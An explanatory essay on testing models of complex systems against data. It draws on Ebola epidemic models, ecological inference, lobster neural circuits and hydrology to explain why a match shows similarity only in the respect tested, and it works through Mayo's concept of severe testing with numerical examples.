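# Testing a Model Against Data: Severity and the Limits of Comparison for Complex Systems

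## What does it mean to test a model against data?

Testing a model against data means comparing the model's output with measurements of the thing it represents, and judging from any mismatch whether the model contains an error. A model here is a set of equations, a set of rules or a program that someone builds to represent a real thing, called the target system. In the textbook chapter *Simulation*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2024) describes a mathematical model as a story about how the data could have come about. Running the model means following that story to produce artificial data, which one can compare with the real data.

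Models of complex systems are among the hardest to test. In *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, Shalizi defines a complex system roughly as one with many parts whose behaviour varies a great deal and depends strongly on the behaviour of the other parts. An epidemic fits this definition because one person's chance of falling ill depends on who else is ill. The overview also briefly discusses what we can learn by comparing such a model with data. It draws on the work of the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds that data support a claim only if they come from a test that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false.

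### An Ebola model beside weekly case counts

During the West African Ebola outbreak of 2013–2015, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, took one of the simplest epidemic models and asked whether it could have produced the case counts from Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. The model sorts a population into people who are susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious and recovered, and goes by the initials SEIR. On average, new infections occur at the rate

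$$\frac{R_0\,\gamma\,S\,I}{N}$$

where $S$ and $I$ are the numbers of susceptible and infectious people, $N$ is the population and $1/\gamma$ is the average time for which a person stays infectious. $R_0$ is the number of people whom one case infects, on average, while nearly everyone is still susceptible. The formula treats a whole country as one well-stirred crowd in which anybody is equally likely to infect anybody else.

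According to the appendices to their 2014 preprint, King and colleagues set the incubation period at 11.4 days and the infectious period at 7 days, and assumed that one case in five reached the official count. They estimated $R_0$ from weekly case counts in a World Health Organization report, getting about 1.2 for Guinea, 1.9 for Liberia and 1.3 for Sierra Leone. Liberia's count rose from about 4 cases in the week ending 1 June 2014 to about 410 in the week ending 14 September.

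The comparison starts with running the model many times. The number of people who catch the disease at each step is random, so simulated epidemics differ, and a single run is a poor guide to what the model predicts. King and colleagues simulated 500 epidemics for each country. Some modellers also vary the parameters between runs to reflect their uncertainty about them. In *Conditional logistic individual-level models of spatial infectious disease dynamics* (2024), each of 500 simulated epidemics uses a new draw of plausible parameter values.

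Modellers must also choose which output to compare with the data, and many had used the running total of cases rather than new cases per week. King and colleagues checked this practice on artificial data with a known $R_0$. They fitted a version of the model without chance events to both kinds of count and computed ranges that should have contained the true value 99% of the time. With running totals, the ranges contained it only about 25% of the time. A running total carries each week's reporting error into every later week, but the fitting method treats the errors as independent. Running totals also rise smoothly, so the model appeared to fit them very well.

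Then the tester needs a test statistic, a number computed from the data that measures how far the data depart from what the model predicts. When King and colleagues plotted ten simulated epidemics over the real counts, the overall trend looked right, but the simulations varied more from week to week. So they computed the correlation between each week's count and the previous week's, which is high when a series changes smoothly and low when it is jagged.

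Even a perfect model would not match the data exactly, because the real epidemic is only one of many that could have happened. The 500 simulations show how much mismatch to expect from chance alone. Each has its own week-to-week correlation, and the real correlation can be compared with the distribution of simulated values. For Guinea, Liberia and the three countries pooled, the real correlation lay at the extreme upper end of the distribution. The team concluded that one should hesitate to interpret the outbreaks in Guinea and Liberia as simple SEIR epidemics. In Sierra Leone the real correlation was less extreme, and the model passed this test.

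### The statistical terms

The null hypothesis is the assumption under test, here that the fitted SEIR model generated the counts. An alternative is a rival account, for instance that Ebola spread mostly within villages and only now and then between them. The p-value is the probability of a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and everything assumed along with it were true. With simulations one can estimate it by counting:

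$$p \approx \frac{\text{number of simulated epidemics with } T \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{\text{number of simulated epidemics}}$$

Here $T$ is the week-to-week correlation in a simulated epidemic, and $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the correlation in the real counts. If 5 of 500 simulations have a correlation at least as high as the real one, $p$ is about 0.01.

To turn this number into a decision, the tester picks a cut-off in advance, often 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when $p$ is at or below it. The cut-off fixes the false alarm rate, the probability that the test signals an error when there is none. At 0.05, a correct model still fails about one test in twenty. Power is the probability, fixed before anyone sees the data, that the test signals a given error if it is present. Simulation can also be used to estimate power. If an epidemiologist simulates 500 epidemics from the village model, and 400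 of them have a week-to-week correlation high enough to make the SEIR model fail, the test has a power of 80% against that alternative, though it may have far less against another.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind its calculation at once, so a small value does not show which assumption is wrong. The Ebola result could reflect a flaw in the SEIR equations, but the counts would also have been smoothed if officials had spread a backlog of late reports over several weeks. The calculation also assumes that the tester did not choose the analysis after seeing the results. King and colleagues picked their statistic because a plot had made them suspicious, so their p-values are better read as a measure of how odd the data look under the model than as exact error rates. A large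 p-value means only that the data are not unusual under the model, and they may be just as ordinary under many others. *P-value, compatibility, and S-value* describes a p-value as an index of compatibility between data and model, not of support for the model.

Bayesian reasoning uses two further terms, likelihood and prior probability. Likelihood is the probability (or probability density) of the observed data, treated as a function of the model's parameters. Wheeler, Rosengart and colleagues (2024), in *Informing policy via dynamic models*, write it as $f(y^*;\theta)$, with the observed data $y^*$ held fixed while the parameters $\theta$ vary. A prior probability is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the data. Bayesian statisticians multiply the prior by the likelihood and rescale the result to get the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data, which a p-value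 does not provide.

### Verification and validation

A program's output can differ from what happens in the world because its designers misunderstood the world or because someone mistyped a line of code. Engineers therefore distinguish verification, which checks that the program does what its designers intended, from validation, which checks the model against the target system. NASA's (2024) standard for models and simulations defines validation as finding out how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". The standard uses "calibration" or "tuning" for a third activity, adjusting a model's parameters to improve its agreement with some reference.

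The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) divides verification further into code verification, which checks that the program carries out the intended algorithm, and solution verification, which checks that the algorithm's output is close to the true solution of the equations. A common method of solution verification is to use smaller steps in time or space and see whether the output converges. King and colleagues simulated their epidemics in steps of a hundredth of a week, so one could halve the step and see whether the results change.

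Shalizi gives an example of what can go wrong without verification. In a famous paper, the biologists Francisco Varela and Humberto Maturana presented a simulated chemistry in which membranes formed on their own and a kind of metabolism then kept them in repair. The work influenced theoretical biology, psychology and sociology. When Barry McMullin tried to reproduce it in the 1990s, the model described in the paper did not produce the published results. The explanation emerged only when the original program turned up among a mass of papers that Varela had left in Chile when he went into exile. One reaction in the program differed from the published description, and the whole effect depended on that difference, which no comparison with real cells would have uncovered.

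Outsiders can seldom make such a check. *Calibration of transmission-dynamic infectious disease models* (Dankwa, Cavalli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 419 models of tuberculosis, HIV and malaria and found program code available for only 20% of them. Validation can be even rarer. *A systematic review to identify research gaps in studies modeling MenB vaccinations*, which covers vaccination against a form of meningitis, found that 44 of 52 studies tuned their models in some way, but only five models had their results checked against data. The reviewers judged that all of them had "face validity", meaning roughly that they looked reasonable.

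The two jobs are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Eric Winsberg points out that modellers sometimes choose equations partly because they cancel out errors in the computation. Neither the equations nor the computation would then pass a test alone, though they may work well together. The distinction still helps in the ordinary case, where a modeller needs to know whether to look for the fault in the program or in the theory.

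NASA's phrase about intended uses matters because a model built by experts can still fail at the job it was built for. Wheeler and colleagues re-examined a project in which four expert teams independently modelled cholera in Haiti from the same data. The teams agreed that only an extensive nationwide vaccination campaign would eliminate the disease, and they forecast a large number of further cases without more vaccination. Haiti then had no confirmed cases from February 2019 to September 2022, for reasons researchers still dispute. Wheeler and colleagues studied three of the four models and found that more careful fitting and diagnosis brought each of them closer to the recorded cases, so part of the problem was a poor fit that nobody had investigated. Each model needed to be tested against the data even though the teams agreed with one another.

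### What one comparison can show

Shalizi points out that people compare particular aspects of a model with particular data about a system, never the whole model with the whole system. A comparison can therefore show at most how similar the two are in those respects. For example, the SEIR model passed a test of week-to-week correlation on the Sierra Leone data, and King and colleagues noted that it did so "by this single metric". When they added further statistics, such as the spread of the counts and the correlations left after removing the growth trend, it became less plausible that the model had produced the data.

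Shalizi's textbook chapter has a simpler example. Old Faithful, a geyser in Yellowstone, tends to take longer to erupt again after a long eruption. A straight line fitted to the data captures this tendency. But waiting times simulated from the line plus random noise of constant size cluster around one value, while the real ones cluster around two. The model therefore gets the average waiting time right but not the shape of the distribution.

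Shalizi treats a comparison as a test for one particular kind of error, out of the infinitely many that a modeller could have made. A good test is very likely to detect that error if it is present and unlikely to report it otherwise. In statistical terms, it has high power against the error and a low false alarm rate. Mayo's notion of severity makes this idea precise and also takes account of the result actually observed. The Ebola study's data could hardly have exposed an error in the reporting rate. In the preprint's appendix, King and colleagues report that the model fit equally well across different assumed rates, because a change in the number of people infected at the start could offset a change in the rate. Their figure of one case in five might be badly wrong, and a good match to the weekly counts would be no evidence that it is right.

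Thinking in terms of errors changes what a modeller does before the comparison. The philosopher Wendy Parker, who also builds on Mayo, complains that much evaluation of simulations only places output and observations side by side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parker wants a catalogue of the common errors in simulations, with ways to test for each. A plot of two similar curves may come from a demanding test or from one that almost any model would pass, and the reader cannot tell which from the plot alone.

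Shalizi also claims that the modeller must decide which features of the model ought to resemble the system, and how closely. Statistics cannot settle this, because every model differs from its target somewhere. King and colleagues suggest that an SEIR model might give more or less sound guidance on the eventual size of the outbreak, and therefore on the need for hospital beds, even though the epidemic was a shifting patchwork of local hotspots. But a government considering restrictions on movement needs a model that represents the patchwork accurately. Shalizi adds that the model should reproduce the chosen phenomena without implying badly distorted or non-existent ones elsewhere.

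Shalizi calls these points truisms about testing hypotheses, but says they are easy to ignore when a modeller faces a system with many strongly interdependent parts and has a model that tries to mirror that complexity. The overview does not explain why at that point, but other passages suggest a reason. When many components interact, people cannot work out in their heads what a model implies, so they know its behaviour only through the outputs they happen to examine. The available data are often totals for large groups, and many different mechanisms can produce the same totals. Shalizi describes an epidemic model that represents every person separately and lets them meet at random, yet only reproduces the behaviour of a model with three variables, the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people. A modeller who simulates a million individuals and matches the national case curve may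 therefore think the match supports the individual-level details, even though the three-variable model would have matched the curve equally well.

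## Why does a match show similarity only in the respect tested?

When a model's output matches the data, the match rules out only models whose output would not have matched. Suppose an epidemic model implies that weekly cases will double within a month, and they do. Concluding that the model is correct would be affirming the consequent ("if A, then B; B; therefore A"), because other models may imply the same doubling. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, give an everyday example: an author promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. A visitor who finds the author at work cannot conclude that it is raining, because the author may have decided to work despite the sunshine.

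Write $f(m)$ for the output that model $m$ predicts and $y$ for the observed value. After a match, the models still in contention are

$$\{m : f(m) = y\}$$

or, when chance plays a part, all the models under which $y$ would not be surprising. If these survivors share some inner feature, the match has pinned that feature down. If they differ in it, the match leaves it open. Election results offer a rare case in which one can work out the whole set by hand.

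### From vote totals to voters

Suppose one group makes up 60% of a district's voting-age population and overall turnout is 50%. Because the ballot is secret, nobody knows the group's own turnout. Inferring the behaviour of individuals or groups from totals like these is called ecological inference, though it isn't specific to ecology.

The group's turnout is lowest if everyone else votes. Out of every 100 people, the others then supply 40 of the 50 votes, and the group supplies 10 votes from its 60 members, a turnout of about 17%. It is highest if nobody else votes, because the group must then supply all 50 votes, a turnout of about 83%. Let $X$ be the group's share of the population, $T$ the overall turnout, $b$ the group's turnout and $w$ everyone else's. The total fixes only a weighted average,

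$$T = Xb + (1-X)w$$

and since $w$ must lie between 0 and 1, $b$ must satisfy

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{T-(1-X)}{X}\right) \le b \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{T}{X}\right)$$

King, Rosen and Tanner (2004), in *Information in Ecological Inference*, trace these bounds to a 1953 article by the sociologists Duncan and Davis. For each value of $b$ within the bounds, exactly one value of $w$ gives the correct total. A model in which 20% of the group and 95% of the others vote fits the total perfectly, as does one in which 80% of the group and 5% of the others vote.

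If the group makes up 90% of the population instead, the same calculation gives a range of only about 44% to 56%. The table also includes a real precinct from King, Rosen and Tanner, where 88% of voting-age residents were black and turnout was 19%.

| Group's share of population | Overall turnout | Possible turnout of the group | Possible turnout of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 17–83% | 0–100% |
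| 90% | 50% | 44–56% | 0–100% |
| 88% (real precinct) | 19% | 7–21% | 0–100% |

The table illustrates two points Shalizi makes about aggregate data. Many individual-level models give the same totals, so matching a total is a weak test between them. Yet totals can put fairly tight limits on individual behaviour, and a modeller can check a model against those limits. A simulation in which 70% of the larger group votes is compatible with the total in the first district but not with the total in the second. In the real precinct, shown in the last column, the total narrows the possible range of black turnout considerably but doesn't limit white turnout at all.

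Adding more districts narrows the range only with an extra assumption about how people in different districts resemble each other. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) shows what can go wrong, using the votes for George Wallace, the segregationist candidate in the 1968 US presidential election. In a survey covering the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of the black respondents who had voted reported voting for Wallace. Yet in North Carolina he did best in counties with larger black populations, which might suggest that black voters favoured him. His support among white voters was higher in those counties.

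The same problem can affect far more elaborate methods. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested several on North Carolina's voter register, which records each person's race and party, so the true answer is known. The share of black voters registered as Democrats was 54 percentage points higher than the share of white voters. A well-known model by the political scientist Gary King, using only totals for 2,465 precincts, put the gap at 72 points. King's model reproduces each precinct's total exactly by construction, but its estimate of the gap was 18 points too high because it assumes that a group's behaviour does not vary with the group's share of the local population. In fact, black voters in heavily black precincts were more likely to be Democrats than black voters elsewhere.

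Weaker assumptions make an answer less likely to be wrong but also less precise. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) assumes only the direction of certain associations, such as whether people of the same party are less likely to be vaccinated if they live in more Republican places. It concludes from US county totals that the Covid-19 vaccination rate was between 5.5 and 47.9 percentage points lower among Republicans than among Democrats.

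All these methods also assume that the total is a sum of what individuals do. In his 1999 review of King's book *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, Shalizi remarked that this assumption is fine for counting heads but "very far from the general case". In a complex system the parts change each other's behaviour, and there is usually no formula for the set of models that fit. A modeller can still search for such models by running a great many versions and keeping those that match the data.

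### Twenty million lobster circuits

*Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) reports such a search for a small neural circuit in the lobster. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts in a repeating sequence. The model has one neuron of each type, joined by seven synapses, the connections through which one neuron inhibits another. The team chose five versions each of two neurons and six of the third, and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage almost fixed. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

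About 20% of them (4,047,375) fired their bursts in the right order. The team then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed if every feature lay within two standard deviations of the average for the real animals. This left 452,516 circuits, 2.2% of the original set. They included all 150 possible combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses appeared at every strength tested, from zero to the maximum.

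Requiring a closer match made little difference. For each of three chosen circuits, one fast, one medium and one slow, the team looked for others that differed from it by less than 10% on every one of the 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 such circuits, and within each group most synapses still covered the whole range. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar result for another kind of model of this rhythm. In a set of circuits with very similar timing, seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

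The rhythm did constrain some parts of the model. The synapse from the second neuron in the sequence to the third was stronger than 3 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance) in only 0.1% of the passing circuits, although the search included strengths up to 100. Experimenters have found that this synapse is weak in real animals too. The fast, medium and slow groups also had different versions of the first neuron, which sets the pace. A match therefore provides evidence about the parts of a model that affect the matched output. If a synapse can change a hundredfold without disrupting the rhythm, because other parts compensate, a realistic rhythm provides little evidence about that synapse.

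These numbers describe a set of models, not a population of lobsters. The 2.2% figure depends on which strengths the team chose to try, and the model leaves out two of the circuit's cell types. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues question whether a database of simulations is a suitable way to learn how much real circuits vary. That is a fair challenge to the biological conclusion, but it doesn't affect the point about testing, because even someone who knew that the true circuit was among the 20 million could not have identified it from its rhythm.

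### Equifinality in hydrology

Hydrologists meet the same difficulty when they model rivers and soils, and they call it equifinality. Freer and Beven (2001), in *Equifinality, data assimilation, and uncertainty estimation in mechanistic modelling*, define it as the existence of many model structures, and many sets of parameters within one structure, that reproduce a system's observed behaviour acceptably. As a simple example, suppose a model predicts river flow from the amount of water the soil can hold, calculated as the soil's depth multiplied by the fraction of the soil that is empty space. One metre of soil with 40% empty space holds as much water as two metres with 20%. The model predicts the same flow for both in every storm, so hydrologists cannot use flow records of any length to determine which version is correct.

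In realistic models the trade-offs involve many parameters at once, and nobody can see them by inspecting the equations. To look for them, modellers run the model with thousands of random parameter sets and plot each run's fit to the data against the value of a single parameter. If the data determine that parameter, the good fits cluster around one value rather than spreading along the whole axis. The hydrologist Keith Beven (2005) presents such plots for a model of soil acidification and water quality in which 12 parameters varied. He warns that searching for a single best set of parameters can distract modellers from asking which models are acceptable at all.

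Despite equifinality, Beven (2018), in *On hypothesis testing in hydrology*, still supports testing, and argues that modellers should decide before any run how far a model may depart from the observations, then reject every version that goes outside those limits. If several versions survive, the modeller should make predictions with all of them. Possibly no version will survive, which a search for the best fit would never reveal, because some version always fits best.

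### The case against validation

Oreskes and colleagues concluded more broadly from such problems that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. They argue that one can prove a statement true only in a closed system, where nothing outside the stated premises can affect the result. A piece of mathematics can be closed in this sense, but a groundwater model is not, because it needs values for properties such as rock porosity, which geologists know only from scattered samples. These samples are usually much smaller than the blocks of rock, metres or kilometres across, that the model treats as uniform. The measurements also depend on assumptions about instruments and the chemistry of the rock.

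If the model's output disagrees with observation, there may be no simple way to tell which of these many assumptions is wrong. If it agrees, other models could have produced the same output, and errors in two assumptions may have cancelled out, especially after tuning. A good match with the past also does not guarantee a good forecast, because small errors that make no visible difference over a few decades can grow over longer periods, and the system itself may change. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies in which researchers checked a groundwater model's forecasts against what later happened. None of the five models had made accurate forecasts.

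Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can confirm a model only partially, and that models are mainly useful for guiding further study and challenging existing ideas. Although they call validation impossible, they allow that a model can be valid in the limited sense that it is internally consistent and has no known or detectable flaws. They deny that anyone can establish that a model accurately represents the actual processes in a real system. The US Department of Energy and the International Atomic Energy Agency defined validation in roughly that way at the time, which Oreskes and colleagues criticise as misleading. NASA defines it as determining how accurate a model is for its intended uses, which requires much less. Some of the dispute is therefore about what "validation" means, and people have used the word inconsistently. Rykiel (1996) found some ecologists describing validation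 as essential and some as impossible, while others held that one can only invalidate a model.

Oreskes and colleagues also accept that more numerous and diverse confirming observations make a model more probable. They even recommend testing a model under conditions quite unlike those of its intended use, because success there supports its underlying ideas. The best reply to them builds on this concession.

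### How far many different matches can go

Sornette, Davis and colleagues, in *Algorithm for Model Validation*, answer that the impossibility of proving a model true is nothing special to models of nature, since no statistical test can prove a hypothesis. What scientists can do is build up trust through successive tests, and the paper proposes a formula for this:

$$\frac{V_{\text{posterior}}}{V_{\text{prior}}} = F\left[p,\ q;\ c_{\text{novel}}\right]$$

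$V$ is the trust placed in the model before and after a test. The multiplier $F$ depends on how well the model's prediction matched ($p$), how well rival models could be expected to do ($q$), and how far the test explored something new ($c_{\text{novel}}$). Repeating an experiment ideally just enlarges the sample, so it should count as part of the same test.

Several different tests together can rule out far more rival models than any one of them. Suppose that a fifth of the rival models pass each test, and that passing one test makes a rival no more likely to pass the next. After ten tests, about one in ten million rivals would remain ($0.2^{10}$). A set as large as the 20 million lobster circuits would shrink to about two.

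A long list of matches can be much weaker evidence than it looks if the tests are not independent, as the lobster study shows. Of the four million circuits that fired in the right order, more than 450,000 also matched on all 15 features. If each feature had excluded half of the remaining circuits, only about 120 would have. One reason so many matched is that the acceptable ranges were generous, and another is that the 15 features contain only six separate pieces of information. Anyone who knows the period of the rhythm, the lengths of the three bursts and the delays before the second and third bursts can calculate the other nine. The 2,465 precinct totals have the same problem, because they all share one blind spot. Sornette and colleagues admit that their formula does not solve this, since experts have to judge how novel each test is, and they must already understand the system to judge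 well.

Intervening in a system can provide evidence that more observation of its ordinary behaviour does not. Shalizi gives the example of certain chemical mixtures that develop rotating spiral waves from a featureless start. A popular early model called the Brusselator correctly predicted the spirals. It also implied that they would form only if the uniform mixture was unstable, in which case they would appear without any help. But chemists could easily prepare a mixture that stayed uniform when left alone and produced spirals when touched with a hot wire. Neither the Brusselator nor its variants could account for this, so researchers had to discard them all, even though every one had matched the spirals.

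An intervention can help distinguish models that agree under ordinary conditions, because their agreement often depends on a balance between their parts that the intervention can upset differently in each model. Prinz and colleagues suggest that their set of realistic circuits might shrink if the circuits also had to work, as real ones do, in the presence of chemicals that alter neurons and synapses. An intervention helps only if the surviving models respond to it differently, and finding one that does this takes separate work. In the soil example, changing the rainfall would not separate the models because depth and empty space affect the flow only through their product, so someone would have to dig a hole and measure the depth.

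The reply therefore refutes the view that agreement with data can never give good grounds for relying on a model. With sufficiently different tests, including interventions, scientists can eliminate nearly all the rivals they have thought of, at least for the conditions in which they ran the tests. They cannot eliminate rivals that nobody has thought of, and the reply is weakest where a model has to forecast conditions that no one can observe or create beforehand. The main policy example in Oreskes and colleagues is the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the geology is almost certain to change eventually. Laboratory experiments and studies of similar rocks elsewhere can rule out many faulty models of such a site. But two models that agree in all of those tests may still give different forecasts for the distant future, and another match with present-day measurements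 is no reason to prefer one if both predicted it.

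## What makes a test of a model severe?

A match between a model and data is informative only if a mismatch would have been likely had the model been wrong. Mayo calls a test severe when it meets this condition, and severity is the probability of that mismatch. This helps explain why matching 15 features of a lobster's rhythm could leave the strength of a synapse undetermined, while a single touch of a hot wire ruled out a whole family of chemical models.

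### From Popper to Mayo

The term comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists learn by trying to refute their theories, not by collecting confirmations. According to *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006), Popper accepted an observation as support for a theory only if it came from a severe test, one in which the theory survived serious criticism.

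Popper's version has trouble with statistical hypotheses. In *We Have Ways of Making You Talk*, a review of Mayo's 1996 book, Shalizi imagines a slot machine that supposedly pays out 99% of the time but pays out only twice in 10,000 plays. No sensible person would still believe the 99% figure, yet the result doesn't contradict it, because two payouts are possible, though extremely unlikely. Popper concluded that scientists have to take "risky decisions" about when to reject a statistical hypothesis.

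Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, found a deeper problem in Popper's account of theories that survive testing. Infinitely many other theories, most of which nobody has thought of, would have survived the same tests, and Popper admitted that survival gives no reason to rely on a theory in future. Mayo proposes asking what the test could have found. A theory may pass a test that its rival failed even though the test checked none of the ways the theory itself might be wrong. Suppose one epidemic model predicts a peak in March and another a peak in May, and the peak comes in March. The first model did better than the second, but the date of the peak may be no evidence about how infection passes within households.

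Mayo uses error probabilities, including the false alarm rate and power, to say how likely a test was to find an error. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out these probabilities in the 1930s. Neyman usually justified a test on the grounds that someone who kept using it would seldom be wrong in the long run. Mayo and the economist Aris Spanos instead use the same probabilities to judge what a particular set of data is evidence for.

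### The severity principle

Mayo and Spanos (2011), in *Error Statistics*, give a weak and a full version of the severity principle. In the weak version, data are not good evidence for a claim if the procedure that produced them had very little chance of exposing the claim as false, even if it is false. In the full version, data are good evidence for a claim to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test with them.

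The weak version is hard to deny. Mayo's 1996 book gives the example of an exam meant to test whether a student can recite all fifty US state capitals. If naming one capital is enough to pass, a pass is hardly a reason to think that the student knows all fifty, even if the student does. Many Bayesian statisticians reject the full version because it makes the strength of evidence depend on results that the test could have given but did not.

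A claim passes a severe test if two conditions hold:

- **S-1:** the data agree with the claim.
- **S-2:** if the claim were false, the test would very probably have given a result that agrees with it less well.

Plotting a model's output next to observations checks only S-1. Severity is the probability in S-2. Adapting a formula that Shalizi gives in a technical note in The Bactra Review, one can write it as

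$$\mathrm{SEV}(T, x_0, C) = P\big(d(X, C) > d(x_0, C);\ C \text{ is false}\big)$$

where $T$ is the test, $x_0$ the observed result, $C$ the claim, and $X$ the result that the test might give on another occasion. The function $d$ measures how badly a result fits the claim, and the semicolon means "calculated on the assumption that".

Mayo and Spanos illustrate this with George, a traveller who weighs himself on several well-calibrated scales before leaving for Paris and again after coming home. None of the scales shows a change, although they easily detect the difference when he picks up a potato weighing a tenth of a pound. The claim that George has gained no more than some small amount has passed severely, because a larger gain would almost certainly have moved at least one scale. Mayo and Spanos say this conclusion is sound because of what these scales could detect on this occasion, not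 because someone who always reasoned this way would seldom be wrong. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to suppose that the scales all respond correctly to the potato but fail to show a change in George's own weight.

In a version from Mayo's 2018 book, which Mayo reprinted in *Severity* (2019), Mayo is the traveller, and three scales all show a gain of four or five pounds after a stay in Britain. Each scale might be slightly off, but together they support a firmer conclusion than any one could, since all three would have to be wrong in the same direction for it to be false. Weighing objects of known weight (Mayo used three one-pound copies of the 1996 book) guards against a fault that the scales share, which adding more scales would not do.

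In the formula, severity depends on the test, the result and the claim together, so we can't say how severe a test is without specifying the other two. George's scales severely test "no more than a pound", but not "no more than a thousandth of a pound" if they cannot register so small a difference. Likewise, in the soil example, a perfect match with the river's flow has zero severity for the claim that the soil is one metre deep.

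### Severity in numbers

Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, uses an example about water temperature. Mayo's *First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests* (2025) gives a fuller version, in which a plant's cooling system has just been repaired after an accident. If the system works, the water the plant discharges has a mean temperature of no more than 150 degrees Fahrenheit. Staff take 100 readings at random times. Single readings have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so the average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{100} = 1$ degree, known as the standard error.

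The null hypothesis is that the true mean, $\mu$, is at most 150. The staff reject it if their average, $\bar{X}$, is 152 or more. A plant running at exactly 150 would produce such an average about 2% of the time, so the false alarm rate is at most about 2%.

Suppose the average comes out at 152. The test signals that the water is too hot, and the natural next question is how much too hot. Take the claim that the true mean is above 151. If that is false, the mean is 151 or lower, and the case hardest to tell apart from the claim is 151 exactly. The severity is the probability of a lower average than the observed one in that case:

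$$P(\bar{X} \le 152;\ \mu = 151) = P(Z \le 1) = 0.84$$

Here $Z$ is the distance of the average reading from the assumed mean, measured in standard errors, and it follows the usual bell curve. For the claim that the mean is above 153, the same calculation gives $P(Z \le -1) = 0.16$. Water at exactly 153 degrees would have produced an average higher than 152 about 84% of the time, so the readings are poor evidence that the water is hotter than 153. The readings therefore give fairly good evidence of an excess of more than one degree, but very little evidence of more than three.

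### When the model passes

Agreement is the more important case for someone testing a model. Suppose the average is 151, below the cut-off, so the test finds no fault with the cooling system. This result is poor evidence that the mean is within its proper limit of 150. Water at 150 degrees would give an average above 151 only 16% of the time, so the claim has a severity of 0.16. Passing a test for an error is therefore not in itself evidence that the error is zero.

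The readings do support weaker claims. If the mean were 153, the average would very probably have come out higher than 151:

$$\mathrm{SEV}(\mu < 153) = P(\bar{X} > 151;\ \mu = 153) = P(Z > -2) = 0.98$$

If the staff had taken only four readings, and these also averaged 151, the standard error would be $10/\sqrt{4} = 5$ degrees and the severity for "below 153" would fall to $P(Z > -0.4) = 0.66$. The severity is lower because four readings from water at 153 degrees would average 151 or less about a third of the time. A plot of the prediction against the observed average would look the same as before, since neither value has changed.

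| Claim about the true mean, given an observed average of 151 | Severity with 100 readings | Severity with 4 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Below 150 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Below 151 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Below 152 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Below 153 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Below 155 | more than 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Below 160 | more than 0.99 | 0.96 |

In the first row, the smaller sample gets the higher figure because an average of 151 counts slightly against the claim that the mean is below 150, and it counts against it less when there are fewer readings. Both figures are far too low to support the claim.

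The last rows show that a very weak claim can easily have high severity. Even with four readings, "below 200" has a severity of practically 1. Mayo and Spanos acknowledge that trivially true claims pass with maximal severity, and they say that scientists must balance severity against informativeness. If a modeller predicts that weekly cases will stay between zero and the population of the country, the prediction passes with maximal severity, but the modeller learns nothing. A severity figure is therefore useful only together with its claim. One way to report both is to fix the severity and give the strongest claim that reaches it. At a severity of 0.95, the 100 readings support "below 152.6" and the four readings support only "below 159.2".

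The claim in the water example is easier to test than most models, partly because one calculation covers every way it could be false. If "the mean is below 153" is false, the mean is 153 or more, and a calculation for 153 is enough because that case is the hardest to detect. But when "this epidemic model is correct" is false, the truth could be any other model, including some that would have matched the data just as well, so even a close match tests the claim with little or no severity. This is a reason to test for one specific error at a time, since a specific error can be put into a simulation.

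Sierra Leone's Ebola counts passed the test of week-to-week correlation. To estimate how severe that test was, an epidemiologist could simulate 500 epidemics in which Ebola spreads mostly within villages, and count how many have a higher correlation than the real one. If 490 did, the claim that Ebola did not spread in this way would have passed with a severity of about 0.98. That figure would hold only for the village model simulated. With more travel between villages, the simulated epidemics would look more like those of a well-mixed population, and the severity could be much lower.

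### Severity is not power

Power also concerns the probability that a test would detect an error, and Shalizi confesses in the technical note to having confused the two "in a fit of stupidity". They differ in the result to which they refer. Power depends on the cut-off, which the tester fixes in advance, while severity depends on the result that actually came out. For a test that the model passes,

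$$\text{power against } \mu_1 = P(\bar{X} \ge 152;\ \mu = \mu_1)$$

$$\mathrm{SEV}(\mu < \mu_1) = P(\bar{X} > \bar{x}_{\text{obs}};\ \mu = \mu_1)$$

where $\bar{x}_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed average. With 100 readings, the power against a true mean of 152 is 0.50, because half of all averages would fall on each side of the cut-off. If the observed average is 151, the severity for "below 152" is 0.84. It would be 0.999 if the average were 149, and only 0.54 if it were 151.9. The power is 0.50 in all these cases, although an average of 149 is obviously better evidence than one of 151.9 that the water is cooler than 152.

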